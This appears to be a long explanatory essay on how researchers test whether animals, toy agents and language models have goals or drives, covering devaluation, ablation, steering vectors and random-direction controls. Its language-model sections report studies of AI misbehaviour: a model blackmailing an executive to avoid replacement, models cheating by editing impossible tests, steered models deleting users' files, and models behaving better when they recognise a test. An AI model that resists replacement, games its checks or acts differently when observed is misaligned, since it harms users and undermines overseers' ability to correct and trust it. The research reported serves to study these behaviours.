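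Combining the devaluation test with lesions can separate a goal from the skill that serves it. *Premotor cortex is critical for goal-directed actions* compares intact mice with mice that had lost part of the premotor cortex. Both groups learned to press a lever for food in two settings. In the first, food came after a random number of presses, and in the second, it came for the first press after a random delay. After devaluation, the intact mice pressed less in the first setting only. The lesioned mice did not press less in either, although they could still press the lever and ate normal amounts. The statistics are not strong, since the key result in the intact mice only just reached significance (p = 0.05) and a missing effect in one group does not prove that the groups differ. However, the finding fits other studies in which damage to the prefrontal cortex made behaviour habitual.

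*Navigation through the complex world* (2023) notes that actions stay sensitive to devaluation when experimenters disrupt the dorsolateral striatum, a deeper region linked to habits. Together with the opposite result from the earlier lesion, this gives a double dissociation between goals and habits.

*Inhibition of vascular adhesion protein 1 protects dopamine neurons* reports that inflammation in a region that supplies dopamine made rats press levers less often, but the rats still preferred the lever whose food had kept its value. Someone who measured only the rate of pressing would wrongly conclude that this region mattered for goal-directed behaviour and that the premotor cortex did not.

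### Devaluation for a network

Changing the reward after training doesn't affect a network with fixed weights, because the reward was used only to adjust those weights. The network can respond to the change only if its input contains information about it. The test can't be run on the maze network, because nothing in its view of a maze could indicate that cheese had become worthless.

*A Unified Theory of Dual-Process Control* (2022) describes a related test on an artificial agent. The agent first learned that "lever press" earned 1 point half the time, while "leisure" always earned 0.1. After 100 to 2,000 trials, pressing stopped earning a reward, and the researchers measured how often the agent still pressed after another 750 trials. This is a reasonable way to model overtrained animals, but it measures how easily further training undoes a behaviour, whereas devaluation requires the behaviour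 to change before any retraining.

Suppose the delivery robot receives a message whenever a machine in the building is switched off. In training it received such messages about the lift, the printer and the tyre pump, but never about the charger. The charger must be left out because, if training had rewarded the robot for staying away after a "charger off" message, it could have learned that response as one more habit. To stay away without that training, it has to combine what "off" means with what it goes to the charger for.

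The researchers run the intact robot and the robot without M with a low battery, a hundred times with the charger on and a hundred times with the message that it is off. They record only whether the robot sets off for the charger, so that it can't discover the truth on arrival. Here are the intact robot's results and two possible results for the robot without M (again, all invented):

| Robot | Sets off, charger on | Sets off, charger off | Reduction |
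|---|---|---|---|
| Intact | 92 | 12 | 87% |
| Without M, case A | 90 | 88 | 2% |
| Without M, case B | 35 | 5 | 86% |

In case A, an ordinary ablation test would find nothing, because the robot sets off almost as often as before. But M made the trip depend on whether the charger worked, and without M only a habit is left. In case B, the ordinary test would show a large fall, and researchers might conclude that they had found the goal. But the robot still gives up on a dead charger as readily as the intact robot does, so M probably supplies perception, skill or a general readiness to move. The proportional reduction is the right measure here, since the plain difference shrinks from 80 runs to 30 in case B only because the robot sets off less often to begin with.

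Case A needs one more check, because a robot that could no longer read the messages would behave the same way. *Dopamine, psychosis and schizophrenia* describes a suitable version of the test, for both humans and rodents, with two actions and two outcomes. The experimenters devalue one outcome and see whether the subject shifts to the other. If the robot without M still gives up on the tyre pump after a "pump off" message, it can read messages, and its loss is specific to the charger. If the intact robot also ignores the "charger off" message, docking was already a habit and M can't have been carrying a goal for it.

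### Is the goal in the network or in the description?

Rajcic and Søgaard (2025) would object to testing for goal-directedness at all. In *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder*, they argue that nobody can measure it objectively, because the answer depends on how the observer describes the agent and its goal. A mouse that runs to some cheese might want that piece, or any cheese, or not to be hungry. It might also be searching for something yellow, in which case part of what makes cheese its goal lies outside the mouse. Different systems can also pursue the same goal by completely different internal means, so there may be no common internal trace to look for.

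To support this last point, they trained up to 1,000 simple networks, each on one of two tasks, then trained a classifier to tell from a network's raw weights which task it had learned. The classifier did no better than chance. This result should worry anyone who hopes to build a universal goal detector. It is much weaker evidence against ablation, which tests what a part does within one network and does not need that part to look the same in any other.

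The argument about descriptions is harder to answer. I think the experimenters' best reply is that observers choose which descriptions to compare but don't choose the result.

Offering a mouse a yellow sponge shows whether it wants cheese or something yellow. Devaluation shows whether it wants a particular food or any food. If two descriptions of its goal predict the same behaviour in every possible test, an experimenter can't be wrong to choose either one. Rajcic and Søgaard themselves accept that measures of goal-directedness can be useful if researchers state their assumptions.

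The drawback of this reply is that a claim about a goal is only as precise as the contrasts behind it. The maze network often walks past the cheese to the corner, so "it wants cheese" is too crude. But its choices are not arbitrary. Mini and colleagues used three distances in the maze to predict whether it would reach the cheese, and were right 82.4 percent of the time, compared with 71.4 percent for always guessing that it would. A better description is that the network goes for cheese that is close and otherwise tends towards the corner, and further mazes could prove this wrong.

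In *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents*, Arghal, Chen and colleagues (2026) study both an agent's behaviour and its internal representations. They had GPT-OSS-20B, a fairly small open language model, move to a goal square on grids written as text. They also trained probes, small classifiers that read the model's activations, to reconstruct the grid as the model represented it. The reconstructed maps had only about 70 percent of squares correct, but they usually put the agent and the goal near the right place.

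The researchers then checked the agent's bad moves against these maps. On average, 57.9 percent of the moves that were wrong on the real grid were right on the agent's own map. This suggests that the bad moves came more often from a poor picture of the grid than from failing to pursue the goal, two causes that can't be told apart from behaviour alone. Some of the matches may be luck, however. On an open grid, two of the four moves are often equally good, so a wrong move has a decent chance of being right on a slightly different map. Consistent with this, the figure was highest, at 88.4 percent, on grids with few walls, and lowest, at 37.4 percent, in mazes where only one move is ever best.

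One of their behavioural tests comes close to devaluation. When a locked door blocked the way, the agent fetched the key every time. When there was no door and the key was useless, it picked up the key in only 17 percent of runs. So whether the agent took the key depended mostly on whether it needed it. But 75 percent of its wrong moves in the doorless grids went towards the key, much as a rat may keep pressing a lever after devaluation. Arghal and colleagues suspect the model learned from its training text that keys in games are worth having.

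They were less successful at changing the agent's behaviour by replacing its activations with ones from grids where the agent or the goal stood elsewhere. Doing this in a single layer, at the positions where the probes read the map, had no useful effect. The agent's moves changed only when they replaced activations in every layer at once, and only at the grid text or just before the answer. The probes can therefore read a map at positions where editing it does not redirect the agent, so the agent may rely on something else to choose its moves.

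## Candidate drives in language models

Researchers can often read information from a language model's activations, as they did with the grid map, without being able to redirect the model by editing that information. This is a bigger problem when the information is supposed to be a motive. In 2026 several groups reported directions in language models with names like "desperate", "task badness" and "pain". These names suggest that the directions push the model to act, a claim that needs evidence.

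### What would make a direction a drive

A drive is a state that changes with circumstances and makes a particular kind of behaviour more likely, as hunger does with eating. It is reasonable to call a direction a drive if it meets these conditions:

- It rises in situations that call for the behaviour, before the behaviour begins.
- Adding to it makes the behaviour more likely, and subtracting from it makes the behaviour less likely.
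- It has these effects at strengths that it reaches when nobody is interfering with the model.

Suppose a direction in the delivery robot's network rises as the battery runs down. The direction might only record the battery level, without affecting what the robot does. If adding to the direction sends the robot to its charger early, and subtracting from it keeps the robot delivering until its battery dies, then the direction also affects when the robot recharges. But if the direction's value normally runs from 0 to 10, and the researchers had to add 100 to see any effect, the experiment mostly shows how the robot behaves in a state it never enters in normal use.

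A direction can also represent a topic. To predict the next word of a novel about a famine, a model has to represent hunger, and this representation may become more active whenever the text mentions an empty stomach, without affecting what the model does. A mood is harder to tell from a drive because it affects behaviour too. But it affects many kinds of behaviour at once, so researchers need to measure other behaviours besides the one they are interested in.

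A direction could meet all three conditions without satisfying premise 4, because pretraining may have built it to predict people's behaviour in stories and post-training may only have reused it.

### Emotion vectors in Claude Sonnet 4.5

Sofroniew, Kauvar and colleagues (2026), in *Emotion Concepts and their Function in a Large Language Model*, looked for emotions in Claude Sonnet 4.5, a model made by the AI company Anthropic. They listed 171 words for emotions and had the model write 1,200 one-paragraph stories for each, in which a character feels that emotion. Then they ran the stories through the model and averaged its activations, starting 50 tokens (words or word fragments) into each story, by which point the emotion should be apparent. If $\bar a_e$ is the average for emotion $e$, the vector for that emotion is

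$$v_e = \bar a_e - \frac{1}{171}\sum_{e'} \bar a_{e'}$$

The subtraction removes what the stories share across emotions, such as being about people. The researchers also ran emotionally neutral text through the model, found the directions that account for half of the variation in the resulting activations, and projected these out of every vector.

One test suggests that vectors made from stories represent more than vocabulary, although such vectors could easily represent topics. In the test, a user writes that they feel great after taking some Tylenol, a painkiller, and asks for help getting more. The "terrified" vector is more active in the model's later layers when the dose is 8,000 milligrams than when it is 1,000, although the two messages differ by only one digit.

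However, the vectors encode whichever emotion matters at that point in the text, even when it doesn't concern the model's own situation. For example, the "desperate" vector also becomes more active while the model reads a desperate email from somebody else. The best place to measure the emotion of the coming reply is the colon after "Assistant", just before the reply begins. Readings there correlated at 0.87 with readings on the reply itself, compared with 0.59 for readings at the end of the user's message.

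To find out whether the vectors affect preferences, Sofroniew and colleagues had the model choose between pairs of 64 activities and gave each activity an Elo score, the rating system used in chess. Activities that activated the "blissful" vector more tended to score higher (a correlation of 0.71), and "hostile" showed the opposite pattern (−0.74). They then steered the model by adding a vector while it read half of the activities. Adding "blissful" raised those activities' scores by 212 points on average, and adding "hostile" lowered them by 303. On the usual Elo scale, an activity that had won half its contests against a rival would now win about 77 percent with "blissful" and 15 percent with "hostile". Across 35 vectors, the more positively a vector's activation correlated with Elo scores, the more steering with it tended to raise them (a correlation of 0.85).

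This is good evidence that the vectors carry something like a positive or negative evaluation. It is weaker evidence of a drive, because the researchers added the vector to the description of the activity. The model may have processed "format data into tables" as describing a more pleasant activity, much as the maze network may have stopped detecting the cheese.

The blackmail experiment comes closer to testing for a drive. Anthropic's *Emotion concepts and their function in a large language model* (2026), a shorter account of the same research, describes the set-up. The model plays an email assistant at a fictional company. It reads that another AI system is about to replace it, and that the executive in charge of the replacement is having an affair. An early snapshot of Sonnet 4.5 used blackmail in 22 percent of runs across a set of similar scenarios, though the released model rarely does.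 In one transcript, "desperate" spiked while the model reasoned that it had only seven minutes left and decided on blackmail, then fell back to normal when the model returned to routine email.

Steering the model by adding "desperate" raised the blackmail rate, and adding "calm" lowered it. *Do Large Language Models Have Emotions?* (Goldenberg and Gross, 2026) reports rates of 72 percent with more "desperate" and less "calm", and 0 percent with the reverse. Subtracting "calm" produced replies such as "IT'S BLACKMAIL OR DEATH. I CHOOSE BLACKMAIL."

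Subtracting the "nervous" vector increased blackmail, so nervousness seems to restrain it. Adding a moderate amount of the "anger" vector also increased blackmail, but with a large amount the model told the whole company about the affair and lost its leverage. This counts as less blackmail, although the behaviour was no better. These differences make it unlikely that steering causes blackmail simply by damaging the model. They also show how much a claim about a drive depends on which behaviour the researchers count.

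The team found a similar pattern in coding tasks with requirements that no honest solution could meet. In one, the model had to add up lists of numbers within an impossibly short time. "Desperate" rose after each failure, spiked when the model considered a shortcut that worked only on the test lists, and subsided once the tests passed. Adding "desperate" increased this kind of test exploitation, called reward hacking, and adding "calm" reduced it.

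Subtracting the "calm" vector led to cheating with outbursts in capital letters. Adding the "desperate" vector increased cheating just as much, but in some cases the model's reasoning read as composed and methodical. So the "desperate" vector can change what the model does without changing its tone, which we would not expect if it only set the emotional style of the text.

Calm does not always make models behave well. *Section 4b*, an online summary of part of the system card (a developer's report on a model's abilities and safety) for Claude Mythos Preview, describes a test on this later model. Steering the model toward "peaceful" or "relaxed" increased destructive actions by about 4 percent, while steering it toward negative emotions such as frustration reduced destructive actions by 5 to 6 percent. This was apparently because positive emotion shortened the model's deliberation. Without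 any steering, positive emotion also rose over the five actions before a destructive one. On this evidence, calm works more like a mood than a drive, because it changes how the model approaches a task, and whether that helps depends on the task.

The condition about natural strength is the hardest to assess. Sofroniew and colleagues express steering strength as a fraction of the average size of the model's activations, and used 0.5 in the preference experiment. That is a large push, and we can't tell from the fraction alone how far "blissful" moves when the model reads about something pleasant.

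*Gemotions*, a small replication on the open model Gemma-4-31B, used a steering strength of 0.05. The model blackmailed in 86 percent of unsteered runs, 89 percent with "desperate" added, 91 percent with "calm" subtracted and 82 percent with "calm" added. The changes are all in the expected direction but small. With a hundred runs per condition, even the gap between 82 and 91 percent would narrowly miss the usual standard of statistical significance.

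### Are these functional emotions?

Anthropic's researchers found what they call "functional emotions", patterns of expression and behaviour that resemble those of a person influenced by an emotion. They do not claim that the model feels anything. The psychologists Goldenberg and Gross say that emotions have two functions, to interpret a situation and to reorganise how the mind processes it, and object that the evidence for both is mixed. They do not object to the lack of a body or of feelings.

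Goldenberg and Gross grant that the model responds flexibly to context. But brain-imaging studies have not found a consistent pattern of activity for each emotion, and fear can look different from one occasion to the next, so a single consistent "fear" vector looks to them more like the concept of fear than the state of being afraid.

This comparison is weaker than it seems, because averaging over 1,200 stories produces one vector per emotion no matter how much the individual cases vary. The vector's existence is therefore poor evidence that fear is always the same in the model, or that the model differs from a brain in this respect. The steering results are better evidence that the vectors are more than concepts.

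Their objection about reorganisation is stronger. Fear narrows a person's attention, speeds up decisions and lasts for a whole episode, whereas the Anthropic study measured mainly what the model wrote and chose. Goldenberg and Gross argue that the model can't reorganise itself like this because each pass through the network has a fixed structure. That goes too far, since attention heads compute their weights from the current activations, and adding a vector can change those weights. Researchers could measure whether the "desperate" vector concentrates the model's attention on the threat.

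The study's own findings support the critics on duration. Sofroniew and colleagues found no emotional state that persists in the model's activity, although the model can retrieve emotions encoded at earlier positions in the text when it processes later ones.

A direction can be a drive without being an emotion, just as thirst makes an animal drink whether or not it counts as an emotion. For "desperate", the important question is whether the strengths it reaches on its own are enough to make the model cheat. A November 2026 study measured this for a closely related direction.

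### When a task is going badly

In *Breaking Bad*, Fischl-Lanzoni, Pandey and colleagues (2026) looked for an activation direction that represents struggling with a task. They had three open models write 1,774 short narratives about 50 everyday jobs, such as tuning a piano or recovering data from a corrupted backup. The work went well in some narratives and badly in others, but none described anyone's feelings or involved cheating. The "task badness" direction is the average activation on the stories where the work went badly minus the average on those where it went well.

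They first checked that task badness did not just respond to large numbers. They told each model in one sentence that its fix had failed the tests for the $N$th time and that the test run had taken $M$ seconds. Task badness rose with the number of failures but not with the number of seconds. It levelled off after about ten failures, so it isn't a simple count of failures either.

The main experiments used Qwen3.6-27B on coding problems whose tests contradict each other. The honest response is to report that the task is impossible, and editing the tests counts as cheating. In runs that ended in cheating, task badness rose from 3.8 to 6.1 percent of the total size of the model's activations over the ten turns before the first edit. In honest runs, it rose by 0.2 percentage points over the same period. After cheating, it fell to 0.8 percent, close to its level on a solvable version of the task,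 while honest runs ended at 5.6 percent.

A direction that only tracked events would also fall after the model cheats, because the tests then pass. The difference between cheating and honest runs before the cheating is more informative, since the honest runs were failing too. But reaching a certain level does not by itself trigger cheating, since 73 percent of the honest runs at some point reached the level at which other runs cheated.

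Steering lowered the rate of cheating on one task and raised it on another. On the first task, the unsteered model cheated in 97 percent of runs, and subtracting a steering vector scaled to 12.5, 25, 37.5 and 50 percent of the activation size lowered the rate to 83, 39, 10 and 0 percent. On the second, the unsteered model cheated in 41 percent of runs, and adding the vector at 12.5 and 25 percent raised the rate to 75 and 87 percent.

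The 0 percent cheating rate is the least useful result. At that dose, in 13 of 20 runs, the model reported that a test had passed right after receiving a message that it had failed. If the model treats its work as finished, it has no reason to cheat. Ordinary checks could miss this problem because the model still solved the solvable version in all 20 runs, where the belief that the tests have passed is correct.

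With 25 percent subtracted, honest runs pointed out the contradiction in the tests in 99 percent of their replies to a rejection. That share fell to 54 percent with 37.5 percent subtracted and 10 percent with 50. The drop in cheating from 97 to 39 percent at the 25 percent dose is therefore the best evidence of a drive. At that dose the model still recognised that the tests were impossible, and its scores on general benchmarks stayed within two points of normal. Honest runs kept submitting fixes until they reached the limit, and runs that still cheated typically did so at turn 62 instead of turn 45.

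The researchers also subtracted other directions at the same strength on the same task:

| Direction subtracted | Runs that cheat |
|---|---|
| None | 97% |
| One random direction | About the same |
| Nostalgia | 83% |
| The task is impossible | 80% |
| Hard but making progress | 77% |
| Desperation | 64% |
| Task badness | 39% |

Subtracting nostalgia lowered cheating by 14 points, even though nostalgia has no obvious connection with failing tests. Some of the effect of task badness may therefore come from pushing the model along any emotional direction. With task badness added, the model also cheated in 87 percent of runs, barely more than the 83 percent with desperation added.

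The name "task badness" may be misleading too. Fischl-Lanzoni and colleagues split the direction into a part built from 53 emotion directions and a remainder. The emotional part accounts for only 34 percent of the direction's squared length. But when they rescaled each part to full strength and subtracted it, the emotional part lowered cheating to 33 percent, while the remainder lowered it only to 70 percent. The direction's effect on cheating seems to come mostly from a blend of negative emotions, and less from the information that the task is going badly.

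Even the best of these results came from steering well outside the natural range. The rise before cheating was 2.3 percent of the activation size, about a tenth of the 25 percent the researchers subtracted. Task badness peaked at 6.5 percent in ordinary runs, so ablating the direction by projection would remove at most about 6.5 percent. The smallest steering dose was nearly twice that.

If the effect were proportional to the dose, a natural rise of 2.3 points would increase cheating on the second task by only about 6 percentage points. This rough estimate could be too low because the researchers steered only one layer, while the natural state is present in many. They conclude that natural variation in this direction probably accounts for only part of the cheating.

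The other two models fit the idea of a drive less well. In Gemma-4-31B, adding 6 percent raised cheating on a contradictory coding task from 42 to 56 percent, and subtracting 12 percent lowered it to 20 percent. But steering had no clear effect on a business assignment where cheating meant copying a competitor's work. Adding 6 percent moved the rate from 35 to 43 in 100 runs, so the experiment could not exclude a modest effect. Fischl-Lanzoni and colleagues suggest that task badness drives only deliberate cheating, and that the instructions for this assignment left it unclear whether copying was allowed. That is plausible, but it needs testing on assignments that differ only in how clear the rule is.

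The GPT-OSS-20B experiment used programming problems that could be solved honestly, but the model also had access to a forbidden function that returned the answer. Task badness was high in runs that failed, whether or not the model cheated. Subtracting the task badness direction at 10 percent strength lowered cheating from 18.7 to 4.0 percent, but adding it at 5 percent did not raise cheating. A comparison with a random direction cast doubt on the reduction as well.

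### How many random directions are enough?

Fischl-Lanzoni and colleagues tried two random directions in GPT-OSS as controls. One left cheating at 18.7 percent. The other cut it to 0.7 percent, lower than task badness did, by making the model write three times as much and solve 60 percent of the problems honestly. By the team's preregistered rule for specificity, the effect of task badness was not specific. As with the Sokoban agent's long routes, testing only one random direction could have led to the opposite conclusion.

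A simple calculation shows how little a few random directions can establish. Suppose researchers try $n$ of them, and $k$ have at least as large an effect as the direction they care about. If that direction were just another random draw, the probability of its ranking so high would be

$$p = \frac{k+1}{n+1}$$

With one random direction, the p-value can't be lower than 1/2, and with ten it can't be lower than 1/11. It takes at least 19 random directions to reach the conventional threshold of 0.05. Running the model more times with each direction makes the estimate of each effect more precise, but it doesn't lower this limit.

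Tagliabue, Dung and Berg (2026), in *The Pain Axis*, used 100. They extracted a "pain" direction from 25 open models by comparing sentences about painful situations with sentences about fear, anger, harmless bodily sensations and other controls. They then steered a version of Qwen 2.5 32B while it chose between two buttons. (They had first fine-tuned the model so that it would stop answering that it has no feelings.)

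Some buttons were described as relieving the model's pain but causing harm, such as deleting the user's files. On all five pairs that included such a button, the pain direction made the model choose it more often than the average of ten random directions did. However, 22 of 100 individual random directions had at least as large an effect as the pain direction ($p = 0.23$). The comparison with the average did not account for how much random directions vary.

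Other choices gave a much clearer result. When the model had to choose between a button that deletes photos of the user's children and one that turns on a desk lamp, it deleted the photos 83 percent of the time with steering and never without it. On this choice and three similar ones, no more than five of the 100 random directions matched the effect of the pain direction.

Tagliabue and colleagues also steered with fear and sadness to check whether the effect was specific to pain or common to unpleasant states. When the alternative was a switch connected to nothing, the model chose to delete the photos 75 percent of the time with pain and 59 percent with sadness, so the effect was not very specific to pain. When the alternative was the lamp, the model chose deletion only 10 percent of the time with sadness and 7 percent with fear.

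The direction has a large effect that holds up against good controls, but it is not a drive in the sense that pain is one for animals, because an animal in pain tries to make it stop. When relief carried no penalty and the other button did nothing, the steered model chose relief 56 percent of the time, compared with 86 percent without steering. It also deleted the photos more often when the button offered no relief (75 percent) than when it did (55 percent).

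When the researchers asked which button would be better to press and then which would be worse, the steered model named the harmful one both times on 52 percent of prompts. That looks more like a bias towards naming the harmful option than a wish for anything.

The effect also disappears in the natural range. Activation along the pain direction rises when a user insults the model or dismisses it as a person. Across 140 such conversations without steering, the model never chose the harmful button in 560 choices. Deleting family photos is an extreme act, so a natural rise in activation might still affect milder choices, but the steering results can't show that it does.

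Random directions also have to be a fair comparison, like the random sets of neurons in the delivery robot. For Gemma, Fischl-Lanzoni and colleagues chose a random direction along which activations normally vary as much as they do along task badness, so a push of the same size was equally unusual in either direction. Pushing along the random direction had no significant effect on the contradictory coding task, which makes the Gemma result on that task more convincing than the GPT-OSS result.

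### Knowing that it is a test

A model might behave well because it recognises that somebody is testing it. Anthropic's system card for Claude Sonnet 4.5 describes an attempt to test this by suppressing that recognition, known as evaluation awareness. The researchers used 100 scenarios in which the model could misbehave to its own advantage, such as by deleting evidence while nobody was logging its actions. Without the suppression, the model remarked more than 80 percent of the time that it seemed to be in a test, and it never misbehaved.

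They then steered against 14 vectors, one at a time. Ten were sparse-autoencoder features with labels such as "Fake or suspicious content" and "Living in a simulation or dream". The other four came from pairs of sentences. One was the activation after "The following is a fictional scenario" minus the activation after "The following is a real scenario".

Suppressing any of the 14 vectors made the model mention tests less often. The rate of misaligned actions rose to at most 8 or 9 percent, and for most vectors it was either zero or between 1 and 5 percent. Ten random vectors of the same length produced no misaligned actions.

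The random directions' count of zero in roughly 1,000 trials rules out sampling luck as an explanation for 8 in 100. The comparison between directions is less decisive, because with ten random directions $p$ for any one vector can't fall below 1/11. Several of the chosen vectors had some effect, which strengthens the comparison. The random features are a fair match only for the ten chosen features, because the researchers did not scale the four sentence-pair vectors to the same length.

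The effect depended heavily on the scenario. In 50 tests of whether the model would sabotage research, it mentioned being tested every time, and suppressing the vectors produced one or a few misaligned actions. In tests involving financial crime, it mentioned being tested only 10 percent of the time but never misbehaved, with or without steering.

An earlier snapshot of the model was more sensitive to steering. In some cases, its rate of misaligned actions on the original scenarios rose above that of the previous model, Claude Sonnet 4, which misbehaved in about 11 percent of those scenarios without steering. Anthropic concludes that evaluation awareness explains some of the improvement during training, and that the model also improved in ways that don't depend on it.

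Anthropic considers several other explanations. The vectors might mix evaluation awareness with ethical behaviour, so that suppressing one suppresses the other. Anthropic thinks this is less likely because the sentence pairs do not refer to good or bad conduct, but it can't rule it out. Steering may also have weakened the model's reasoning. In one case the model deleted incriminating files without any of the deliberation that normally precedes misbehaviour, as if it were carrying out every action available. And even if the vectors do represent awareness of a test, recognising a test might remind the model of its principles rather than lead it to behave well for its examiners' benefit.

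Evaluation awareness is a weak candidate for a drive. The experiments only suppressed it, and strengthening it could not have reduced misbehaviour because the starting rate was already zero. In 1,000 unsteered runs of the earlier snapshot, where evaluation awareness varied naturally, four of the features predicted which runs would misbehave only slightly better than chance, even among runs where the model did not mention a test.

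Evaluation awareness is more naturally seen as a belief about the situation, which can change what a model does without changing its goals. In longer simulated conversations, suppressing some of the vectors made the model more willing to go along with harmful instructions, but it did not start to pursue harmful goals of its own, which fits this reading.

Anthropic repeated the test in 2026 on an early version of Claude Mythos Preview. The system card describes three vectors, one each for recognising a test, being monitored, and behaving differently when observed. For controls, Anthropic used differences between sentences such as "The train arrived at the station" and "The train left the station". These are better controls than random features because Anthropic built them the same way as the vectors under test.

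Suppressing the three vectors moderately increased misaligned behaviour, mainly cooperation with people who wanted to misuse the model. It had little effect on deception, power-seeking or self-preservation. The steered model still behaved better than the unsteered Claude Opus 4.6 and Sonnet 4.6.

The same card has better evidence that the awareness rises in the right situations. The researchers used a tool that turns activations into short verbal descriptions, and found signs of evaluation awareness in 7.6 percent of the model's turns during audits, compared with about 0.3 percent in ordinary coding work inside the company. But a vector made from prompts with and without a mention of testing agreed only weakly with this tool, so the two methods may not be measuring quite the same thing. The steering experiments relied on vectors made from such prompts.

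The question still applies to newer models. In the card for Mythos 5, Anthropic again reports significant rates of evaluation awareness that the model does not always verbalize.

### Five traits, one change in behaviour

A steering vector can reliably change a model's behaviour and still be labelled with the wrong trait. In *Behavioral Steering in a 35B MoE Language Model via SAE-Decoded Probe Vectors*, Yap (2026) looked for separate directions for five traits of an AI agent: autonomy, eagerness to use tools, persistence, willingness to take risks and deference to the user. For each trait, Yap wrote prompts meant to bring it out and prompts meant to suppress it, then trained a probe to tell the two sets apart from the model's sparse-autoencoder features. Yap then converted the probe's weights into a direction in the model's activation space and used it as the steering vector.

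The model, Qwen 3.5-35B-A3B, then worked through 50 tasks with tools for running code, searching the web, handling files and asking the user for help. Without steering, 78 percent of its tool calls were requests for help. Adding the autonomy vector at a multiplier of 2 cut requests for help from about one per task to one per eight tasks, and raised other tool calls from 0.3 to 2.1 per task.

All five vectors reduced requests for help, so the apparent drive towards acting independently was not specific to one vector. None of them had its largest effect on its own trait. Adding the deference vector made the model defer less, and adding the persistence vector reduced persistence but affected the measures of autonomy and deference most. Yap concludes that the vectors mostly move a single tendency to act instead of asking, and differ mainly in what the model does next. With the autonomy vector,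 for instance, 48 percent of tool calls ran code, while with the tool-use vector at a multiplier of 3, 88 percent were web searches.

The measurements exaggerate this pattern. Yap scored a run as autonomous if it contained no request for help, and as deferential if it contained one, so the two scores are exact opposites. A run in which the model stops calling tools altogether also counts as autonomous. This probably explains much of the apparent autonomy under the persistence and risk vectors, which at higher strengths suppressed requests for help without replacing them with other actions. The evidence for a shared tendency is stronger for the autonomy, tool use and deference vectors, because all three also increased the number of other tool calls.

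The vectors are nearly at right angles to one another, so the shared tendency is not a single direction in the model. Because steering with such different vectors led to similar behaviour, it is important to know whether a random vector would do the same, but none of the 35 steered conditions used one.

Adding the autonomy vector only while the model processed the prompt worked, but adding it only while the model generated its response had no significant effect. The choice between asking and acting therefore seems to be largely settled before the reply begins. Researchers who intervened only during the reply might wrongly conclude that the vector has no effect.

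The risk vector shows most clearly that predicting a behaviour does not establish what causes it. Yap's probes for risk and tool use read the same layer through the same autoencoder and explained 79.5 and 79.2 percent of the variance in their labels. Adding the tool-use vector made the model use more tools, but adding the risk vector only made it do less. Yap describes the risk direction as one that accompanies bold or cautious behaviour without causing it.

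The direction may represent only a topic. The probe's labels recorded whether Yap had written a prompt to encourage risk-taking, not whether the model then took a risk, so a direction could score well just by tracking whether the prompt was about boldness.

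## Off-target damage: when the intervention breaks something else

Adding the risk vector made Yap's model do less, but any vector that disrupted the model might have done the same. Premise 3 rules this out by requiring that behaviour B fall because M's contribution is missing, not because the intervention caused other damage. An intervention can cause such damage by altering other parts along with M, by removing something that every behaviour depends on, or by disrupting working parts that receive M's output.

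### When the tool hits more than its target

Geneticists have made most knockout mice from stem cells of a strain called 129, then bred the resulting mice with another strain. DNA passes from parent to offspring in long stretches, so a mouse that inherits the disabled gene also inherits the 129 versions of the neighbouring genes. Its normal littermates have the other strain's versions. Any difference between the two groups could therefore come from the disabled gene or from its neighbours.

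The review *Gene Targeting Using Homologous Recombination in Embryonic Stem Cells* calls this the hitchhiking gene problem and notes that researchers still often ignore it. It is a particular problem for research on behaviour, because 129 mice are extremely passive, do badly at some learning tasks, and can lack most or all of the corpus callosum, the bundle of fibres that joins the two halves of the brain. A knockout mouse may therefore learn slowly because of its 129 ancestry rather than the missing gene.

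*Clustered Gene Expression Changes Flank Targeted Gene Loci in Knockout Mice* compared gene activity in several kinds of knockout mouse with activity in normal mice. More of the genes with altered activity lay near the disabled gene than expected by chance, most likely because they had come from the stem cells. Repeated crossing with the second strain shortens the stretch of stem-cell DNA but rarely eliminates it. *Genetic quality assurance and genetic monitoring of laboratory mice and rats* cites an estimate that nearly 1,000 protein-coding genes could be abnormally active in the 129-strain segments that remain in such lines.

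The cutting tools also cause off-target damage. Cre can cut DNA at places that resemble its loxP markers, and *Rapid Knockout and Reporter Mouse Line Generation and Breeding Colony Establishment* lists harm to the gut, lungs and heart among the reported results. CRISPR, a newer method, guides a cutting enzyme to a sequence of about 20 DNA letters, but the enzyme sometimes also cuts where a few letters differ. Drugs used to silence a brain area can spread beyond it. According to the review *What can we learn from inactivation studies?*, silencing tissue outside the area exaggerates the deficit, while leaving some of the area active can hide it.

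Zeroing a neuron directly changes only that neuron, but it can still cause off-target damage because one neuron or direction may carry two kinds of information. *Super Weights in LLMs and the Failure of Selective Training* (Subramanian, Akinfaderin and Sehwag, 2026) cites earlier work on neurons that store a particular kind of fact. That work found that different kinds of fact share neurons, and that switching off the neurons for one kind can affect another.

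A small calculation shows how much damage this can do. Let $v$ be the direction that researchers remove and $b$ the direction for some other concept, both of length 1. Taking away an amount $m$ along $v$ changes the amount along $b$ by

$$-m\,(v \cdot b)$$

Suppose the delivery robot's charger has always stood in a dark corridor. Researchers build a "charger" direction $v$ by subtracting the robot's average activations without the charger in view from those with it. This direction partly captures darkness, and its overlap $v \cdot b$ with the real darkness direction $b$ is 0.6. If they subtract 10 along $v$, the darkness reading falls by 6, so the robot switches off its headlamp and drives past the charger. Subtracting 50 would make the side effect worse, lowering the darkness reading by 30. The researchers think they have removed the robot's interest in charging, but testing it with a charger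 in a well-lit room would expose the mistake.

### Parts that everything depends on

Roughly 15 percent of knockout mice die before adulthood because the missing gene is essential. Such a death clearly doesn't show that the gene was for learning mazes. A language model missing an essential part still produces text, so it is easier to mistake general damage for the loss of a specific function.

Yu, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *The Super Weight in Large Language Models*, found that removing a single weight, out of billions, can destroy a model's ability to write. They measured the damage by perplexity, which is roughly the number of equally likely words that the model's predictions leave open at each step. Subramanian and colleagues repeated the test on five models. They also gave the models ARC-Easy, a set of science questions with four options each, on which guessing scores about 25 percent:

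| Model | Weights zeroed | Perplexity | ARC-Easy accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo-1B | 2 | 13.1 → 47,951 | 60.6% → 27.0% |
| OLMo-7B | 2 | 9.6 → 42,024 | 73.3% → 60.5% |
| Phi-3-mini | 6 | 9.5 → 3,543 | 81.9% → 34.3% |
| Mistral-7B | 1 | 8.1 → infinite | 80.3% → 25.6% |
| Llama-3-8B | 3 | 7.4 → infinite | 80.8% → 25.1% |

The Apple researchers who carried out the original study explain how one weight can matter so much. The weight sits in an early MLP block and produces an enormous activation, which the residual stream carries through the later layers at the same size, whatever the prompt. At the output, this activation lowers the scores of very common words such as "the". Removing the weight makes those words far more likely and content words less likely.

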